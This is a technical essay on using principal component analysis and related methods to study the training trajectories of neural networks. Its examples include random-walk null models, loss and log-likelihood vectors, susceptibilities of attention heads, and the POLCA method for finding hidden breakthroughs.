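The fairest null is a random walk with the same step sizes as the network, and it does not need a simulation. For such a walk, the squared distance between any two checkpoints is the sum of the network's squared step sizes between them. Computing the eigenvectors of a table of these sums, as in intensive PCA, gives the walk's score curves, apart from scale, and the step at which its second score would turn.

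Random jitter from the latest training batches can inflate the distances between neighbouring checkpoints, so it is better to measure distances over longer intervals. If the network's turn is far from the training step predicted by a random walk with those distances as its step sizes, the random walk does not explain the turn. If the turn is close to the prediction, it may still mark a real event, but PCA provides no evidence for one.

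There is a precedent in neuroscience for matching the null to the data. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning* simulated neurons that all produced the same bell-shaped burst of activity at random times, and the first two components formed a horseshoe. In a related simulation, the paper compared apparent rotations with those in permuted data, with and without matching the original data's covariance.

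A high cosine content for the second score is a reason for doubt, but a low one does not rule out random movement. The random walk that stopped after a fifth of the run has a cosine content of 0.36 for the first score and only 0.01 for the second. Computing the cosine content from checkpoints evenly spaced in accumulated squared distance fixes this.

Economists have a similar problem with prices and other series that wander over time. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) recommends always comparing an analysis of the series with an analysis of their changes. For a network, this means also applying PCA to the differences between function vectors at successive checkpoints.

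In a random walk of 1,000 steps, the differences between successive positions are perpendicular, so each principal component explains only about 0.1% of their variation. Adding a steady push one tenth as large as the random part of each step raises the first component's share to about 1.1%. With the same push, the first component of the positions themselves explains 93%, which makes the shared direction look far stronger than it is at any one step. PCA of the differences should not subtract their average, because that would remove the steady push.

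The method can also test whether a turn is real. If a network moves along one direction and later moves back, that direction should be prominent among the differences over long intervals. In a random walk, the second component is a mixture of many unrelated steps, so it does not stand out.

**Other inputs and seeds.** A turn should survive a change to new inputs of the same kind. Repeating the training with new seeds is a more demanding test. Random walks with the same pattern of step sizes all turn at the same step, so the loadings of the second component are more informative than the timing of the turn. Separate random walks move in unrelated directions, so the inner product of their loadings is close to zero. A much larger inner product between two training runs would show that they turned in a similar way. That similarity could still come from the shared training data and starting function,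 so it does not identify an event.

The loadings show which outputs a turn involves. One could go beyond the unsigned averages that Carroll and colleagues computed by measuring the angle between the second direction and the difference between the two ideal predictors' function vectors. This would preserve the signs and give a single number to compare across seeds and architectures.

The best behavioural or internal measures isolate one ability. To test whether their language model was learning common sequences of n tokens, Hoogland and colleagues divided its loss at position n of ordinary text by its loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences. The ratio rose to several times its baseline for sequences of three and four tokens. If the model had merely got better at using n tokens of context, both losses would have fallen and the ratio would have changed little.

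Researchers should choose the measure before looking at the turn. Suppose a researcher tries 20 unrelated measures, each of which changes at a random point in training. The chance that at least one changes within 5% of the run on either side of the turn is about 88%.

An internal measure may also change much earlier than the outputs. In the language model, the attention heads that later became induction heads started to work together near the beginning of the second stage, with one head reading from the internal directions that another wrote to. In-context learning did not emerge until two stages later. Failing to find an internal change at the step of a turn therefore does not prove that the turn is an artefact.

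### Why the checks do not show cause or mechanism

A turn that passes every check marks a repeatable change in the outputs, at a known time and on known inputs. But the checks are observational, so they do not establish what caused the change. If a score and a behavioural measure turn together, one change may have caused the other, or a third may have caused both. Even if one turns slightly earlier, that does not show it caused the other, because some measures detect the same change sooner than others.

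To test for a cause, researchers have to change the training. For example, they could copy the network with 64 tasks at step 5,000, while it is still approaching ridge, and continue training one copy on the same pool and the other on new tasks. If only the first copy turned away from ridge, the limited pool would be a cause of the turn. Turnbull and Simon made a related intervention when they removed the kurtosis from a task pool.

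Even a successful experiment of this kind would not reveal the mechanism, because function vectors leave it out. A network that moves away from ridge regression might be replacing one internal procedure with another, or keeping the same procedure and adding corrections to it. Telling these apart requires interventions inside the network, such as removing individual attention heads, as Olsson and colleagues did. Trajectory PCA can help researchers choose which checkpoints and inputs to use for such an experiment.

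## Trajectories of losses and susceptibilities, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, researchers have also built trajectory matrices whose rows are not function vectors but record each checkpoint's loss on each example, how its attention heads respond to a change in the data, or its weights. Distance between checkpoints means something different in each kind of matrix, so a change that is large in one may not show up in another.

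### Losses on individual examples

The ICLR Blogposts tutorial records each checkpoint's losses on a fixed set of examples and applies PCA to the resulting vectors, much as Olsson and colleagues did with per-token losses. It demonstrates this on a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trains on 80% of the possible pairs for 500 epochs. It first memorises those pairs, while its loss on the held-out pairs stays high. Much later that loss drops sharply, a phenomenon known as grokking, and the path in the PCA plot changes direction at the same moment.

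This shows that the method can find a known change, but the agreement is not independent confirmation, because the PCA used losses on held-out pairs and the validation loss is an average of such losses. When those losses all begin to fall, the loss vector has to move in a new direction.

PCA adds more when the average loss shows nothing, as in the tutorial's hypothetical model that learns one half of its data and then the other. Suppose the loss on every example in the first half of the data falls steadily from 1 to 0 during the first half of training, and the loss on the rest does the same during the second half. The average loss then falls in a straight line, but the loss vector makes a right-angled turn at the midpoint of training. PCA returns two components, which explain 80% and 20% of the variance. The second component's loadings have one sign on the first half of the data and the opposite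 sign on the other, so a researcher could discover the two groups from the signs alone.

Like Olsson and colleagues' token losses, these vectors don't show which wrong answer the network gave. If the correct sum is 7, one checkpoint might give 7 a probability of 0.1 and 8 a probability of 0.9, while a later one gives 0.1 to 7 and 0.9 to 50. Both have a loss of 2.3 nats, so this entry of the loss vector does not change. If the outputs are instead represented as square roots of probabilities, the squared distance between the two checkpoints' outputs is 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

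The same can happen in regression. In the earlier example of a pool with only the tasks 1 and −1, ridge estimated a coefficient of 0.44 after one pair and dMMSE estimated 0.9993. If the next x is 1 and its y is 0.72, ridge's prediction is too low and dMMSE's is too high, but both have a squared error of about 0.08. A network could switch from ridge to dMMSE without changing its loss on that example. The switch would show up in the losses on other examples, because an exact tie on all of them is very unlikely.

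Squared errors can also add bends that the outputs don't have. Suppose a network's outputs move in a straight line, so that its output on input i is aᵢ + s·dᵢ, where s increases during training. With yᵢ as the correct answer, the loss on that input is

(aᵢ − yᵢ)² + 2s·dᵢ(aᵢ − yᵢ) + s²dᵢ².

The s² term generally turns the straight line into a parabola, unless the network's outputs move straight toward the correct answers, in which case all its losses shrink by the same factor. A path of losses can therefore bend even when the network's outputs don't change direction.

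The tutorial also fits a hidden Markov model to summary statistics of the weights, such as the norm, mean and variance of each weight matrix. The model assumes that training passes through a few unobserved states and infers the state of each checkpoint. It found three phases that roughly match memorisation, generalisation and convergence, although it was fitted without the losses. This gives explicit boundaries between phases, which PCA does not. But a hidden Markov model would also divide a smooth process into states, because it assumes that states exist.

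### Log-likelihood vectors of language models

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents each language model as a vector with one entry for each of 10,000 texts. Each entry is the log-probability the model gives to the whole text, which is the negative of its total loss on that text. The method then subtracts each model's average over the texts, then each text's average over the models.

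After this centring, the squared distance between the vectors of two models, divided by the number of texts, is about twice the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the models, provided they give similar log-probabilities to each text. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For models p and q, it is the average of D over texts drawn from p, where D is a text's log-probability under p minus its log-probability under q. The probabilities under q must add up to 1, so the average of e^(−D) over the same texts is 1. For small D, e^(−D) is close to 1 − D + D²/2, so the average of D is about half the average of D² and, to the same accuracy, half the variance of D. The squared distance divided by the number of texts is exactly this variance as measured on the chosen texts.

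The approximation assumes that both models are already close to the distribution that produced the texts, which is untrue of a network at the start of training. Centring also removes average performance, so an equal improvement on every text would not change a model's position. Adding up the token losses in a text can also hide opposite changes. Olsson and colleagues' models became better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at predicting "Potter" in the same paragraph, and these changes are separate in the token losses but can cancel in a log-likelihood vector.

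*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* applies the method to checkpoints of Pythia language models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. Late in training, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte of text. Fully trained models that differed only in random seed were about 0.1 bits per byte apart, and models of different sizes were 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte apart.

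The paper also measures how the squared distance from a checkpoint grows with further training. In a random walk, it grows in proportion to the number of steps, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the exponent was 0.83 to 1.1 for the weights but only 0.15 to 0.33 for the log-likelihood vectors. With an exponent of 0.2, ten times as many steps multiply the squared distance by only 1.6.

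Late in training, Pythia's weights spread like a random walk while its predictions barely move, so the random-walk null fits the weights much better than the predictions. The paper attributes this to many different weight settings giving the same function. Small fluctuations around a nearly fixed function would also give an exponent close to zero, as in an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process whose spread has levelled off. The measurements cover only the last part of training, so they don't show how the predictions move earlier, when most learning happens.

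The paper maps these trajectories with t-SNE, so the map's axes have no loadings. PCA of the same vectors would take little compute, since 154 checkpoints and 10,000 texts make a table of 1.5 million numbers. Olsson and colleagues' PCA of token losses included a larger model, but with far fewer checkpoints.

A few components may not explain much of the variance in larger models. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies PCA to the unembedding weights, which convert a language model's internal vectors into logits. One set of 256 directions, shared by all checkpoints, explained 41% of the variance for Pythia-160M and 23% for Pythia-1B. These shares are not comparable with those from trajectory PCA, because here every token at every checkpoint has its own row, so much of the variation is between tokens rather than over time.

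### How attention heads respond to a shift in the data

Outputs and losses don't show which part of a network produces them. *Structural Inference* uses susceptibilities, which measure how one component, such as an attention head, responds to a small change in the data. Their definition uses the sampling procedure for the local learning coefficient, which favours low-loss weights near a checkpoint.

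1. Sample settings of the head's weights in this way, keeping the rest of the network fixed.
2. Record the rise in loss, φ, for each sample. The average of φ measures how tightly the data constrain the head.
3. Mix a small fraction h of another dataset, such as computer code, into the original data. This changes which settings have low loss, and therefore changes the average of φ.
4. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which that average changes with h, divided by nβ, the constant that sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

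It isn't necessary to sample again for each new dataset. The probability of a setting is proportional to exp(−nβL), where L is its loss, apart from the pull towards the checkpoint. Mixing in the fraction h adds hΔL to L, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. Differentiating the average of φ gives −nβ times the covariance of φ and ΔL, so

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

As a simplified example, suppose four samples raise the loss on ordinary text by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that ΔL in the same samples is 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average product is 0.07 and the product of the averages is 0.045, so the covariance is 0.025 and χ is −0.025. Damage to this head hurts predictions of code more than predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that the head helps to predict code. A positive value suggests that the head lowers the probability of the correct tokens. (The paper's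 estimator differs slightly, because it takes the average of ΔL from samples in which all the network's weights vary.)

### Joint PCA of susceptibilities

An appendix to *Structural Inference* applies joint trajectory PCA to the 16 attention heads of the small language model from 2024. Each row of the matrix holds the susceptibilities of all 16 heads to one dataset at one of 29 checkpoints. The paper standardises each column. There are more than a dozen datasets, including code, patents and court opinions, each with its own trajectory. All the trajectories come from a single training run, whereas each of Carroll and colleagues' came from a different network.

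| Component | Explained variance | Main loadings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.8% | all heads |
| 2 | 10.8% | positive on a head that attends to the previous token, negative on six second-layer heads that predict common token sequences |
| 3 | 1.6% | strongly negative on the two induction heads, with both signs in the first layer |

The first component mainly reflects the similarity in how the heads respond. It explains 85.8% of the variance across 16 standardised columns, which would imply an average correlation of about 0.85 between heads if its loadings were exactly equal.

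The other two components are more useful. They separate the two induction heads from the six other heads in the same layer, so differences between layers can't explain the separation. Earlier experiments had identified the same two groups, but the PCA didn't use that information. Smooth trajectories tend to produce cosine-shaped scores, but this doesn't explain why heads with similar functions have similar loadings.

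The joint PCA did not recover the whole induction circuit, the set of heads that work together to continue repeated text. In the third component, a first-layer head in the circuit had the opposite sign from the induction heads. The paper's main analysis used susceptibilities to individual tokens at the end of training and analysed each layer separately. Its second component did group the circuit's heads in all four training runs. That component explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so keeping only enough components to reach 90% of the variance would have discarded it.

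*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) follows individual tokens over time in the same model. It represents each token in its context by its susceptibilities for the 16 heads and maps the tokens at four checkpoints with UMAP, a non-linear method similar in purpose to t-SNE. Each point on these maps is a token, not a checkpoint. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when induction heads were forming, the second principal component's share of the variance among repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

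The maps also showed a group of tokens the researchers had not been looking for, made up of spaces that follow other spaces. These split off from the remaining tokens, and at the end of training their position depended on how many spaces came before them. Wang and colleagues infer that the model learned to count spaces, though they can't yet explain how. The tokenizer may have made this unusually prominent by treating many spaces as separate tokens. *Patterning* (2026) followed up by changing the training data, which stunted this group and produced a similar one for delimiters such as brackets. This is stronger evidence than the maps alone that susceptibilities respond to what a model learns from its data.

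Susceptibilities are expensive to estimate. For all the attention heads at a single checkpoint, *Structural Inference* reports costs of about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. The paper also expresses doubt that PCA alone will reveal interesting structure in larger models.

Sampling is also difficult. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) found that standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only that pull.

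Ji and colleagues instead measured the curvature of the loss around each of 144 model components at all 154 checkpoints. They used a bracket-matching task for which they had identified the relevant components by intervention. Changes in a component's curvature tended to accompany changes in its causal effect on the task, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. The first principal component of the susceptibility PCA, which loads on every head, may reflect a similar shared trend.

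### Grouping examples by how their losses change

PCA gives every example a loading on every component, but the researcher has to decide which examples belong together. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. One example may depend on several skills that the network learns at different times, so the paper's method, POLCA, splits each loss curve into parts before grouping the examples. POLCA has four steps.

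1. At intervals during training, find the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply. Keep each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For each pair of successive checkpoints, multiply the network's movement along a direction by the slope of an example's loss in that direction. With a correction for curvature, this estimates how much of the change in loss came from that movement.
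3. Add up these contributions over training to get one curve for each example and direction.
4. For each direction separately, group the examples with similar curves.

Suppose an example's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and 1 along another, and the network moves 0.1 along each. The first movement changes the loss by −0.2 and the second by 0.1. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.1, which hides the increase from the second movement.

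Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers, to see whether the groups would separate digits that require a carry from those that don't. They also counted groups with a hidden breakthrough, meaning groups whose curves accelerated most after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
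|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Roughly half of random additions carry into the tens or hundreds digit, so at 51%, ordinary loss curves hardly separated the carries. They did separate the digit positions, which the network learned at clearly different times. The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it regroups the examples for each direction and so has more chances to produce one nearly pure group.

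The curves fall partly because, for each direction, the researchers discarded every token whose loss rose along it. This removed 47% of the tokens in the arithmetic experiment and 53% in a second experiment on English text. If the direction were irrelevant to most tokens and their losses rose or fell along it by chance, this step would remove about half. The carries are better evidence because the researchers did not use them to select tokens.

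The English experiment used a transformer with 40 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers refined these descriptions by hand, so the count would be more informative if compared with the same count for random groups.

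POLCA's curves can all fall throughout training, whereas in trajectory PCA, later components have to reverse direction if the first moves steadily. But POLCA needs gradients for every example and closely spaced checkpoints, which were only 20 steps apart in the arithmetic experiment. Kangaslahti and colleagues say the main obstacles to using it on large models are the need for frequent checkpoints and the computation required to find the directions of sharpest curvature.

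### One number per checkpoint

In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) reduced the weights at each checkpoint to a single number. They trained a network with about 50,000 weights to classify handwritten digits from MNIST and calculated the distances between its weights at different epochs. They then applied classical multidimensional scaling, which places the checkpoints on a line in a way that preserves these distances as well as possible. With Euclidean distances, each checkpoint's position on the line is the first PCA score of its weights.

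They used this scalar to study chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow exponentially. They started pairs of networks with weights that differed by at most 10⁻⁸. At a learning rate of 10, the difference between the two networks' scalars grew exponentially for about 30 epochs and then levelled off. Chaos measured with the scalar also depended on the learning rate in the same way as chaos in the full weight space.

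If the difference between two weight vectors grows exponentially, its projection onto almost any fixed direction grows at the same rate, so a scalar that preserves this rate doesn't necessarily capture what the networks are learning.

Jiménez-González and colleagues also compared when the scalars stopped separating with when the networks' accuracy curves stopped resembling each other. The correlation between these times was 0.69 across different starting weights. They attribute part of the mismatch to accuracy, which can stay constant while the weights change, as it does before grokking. Weights can also move apart without changing the function.

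### What each description would detect

The table compares the descriptions on three hypothetical changes.

| Description of a checkpoint | One wrong answer replaces another with the same loss | One token becomes easier and another harder in the same text | A computation moves to another head, with the same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | detects | detects | misses |
| Loss on each token | misses | detects | misses |
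| Log-likelihood of each text | misses | misses if the changes cancel | misses |
| Susceptibilities of heads | may detect | may detect, but averaging over a dataset can hide it | should detect |
| POLCA curves | may detect | detects | may detect |
| First PCA score of the weights | only if the weights move along the main axis | only if the weights move along the main axis | only if the weights move along the main axis |

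Susceptibilities should detect a computation that moves between heads because they depend on the loss at nearby weights as well as at the checkpoint. Once a head no longer contributes, small changes to its weights stop affecting the loss, and its susceptibilities fall towards zero. POLCA might also detect the move, but only if the contributions along different directions cancel rather than each being zero.

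Outputs are the best starting point for studying the transformers that approached ridge and then turned to dMMSE, because both predictors can be placed in the same plot. One could also plot the predictors' losses, but a network can have the same losses as ridge without making the same predictions. Susceptibilities could help show whether the network replaces its internal procedure when it leaves ridge or only adds corrections. If the attention heads that mattered near ridge stopped mattering afterwards, that would be evidence of replacement.
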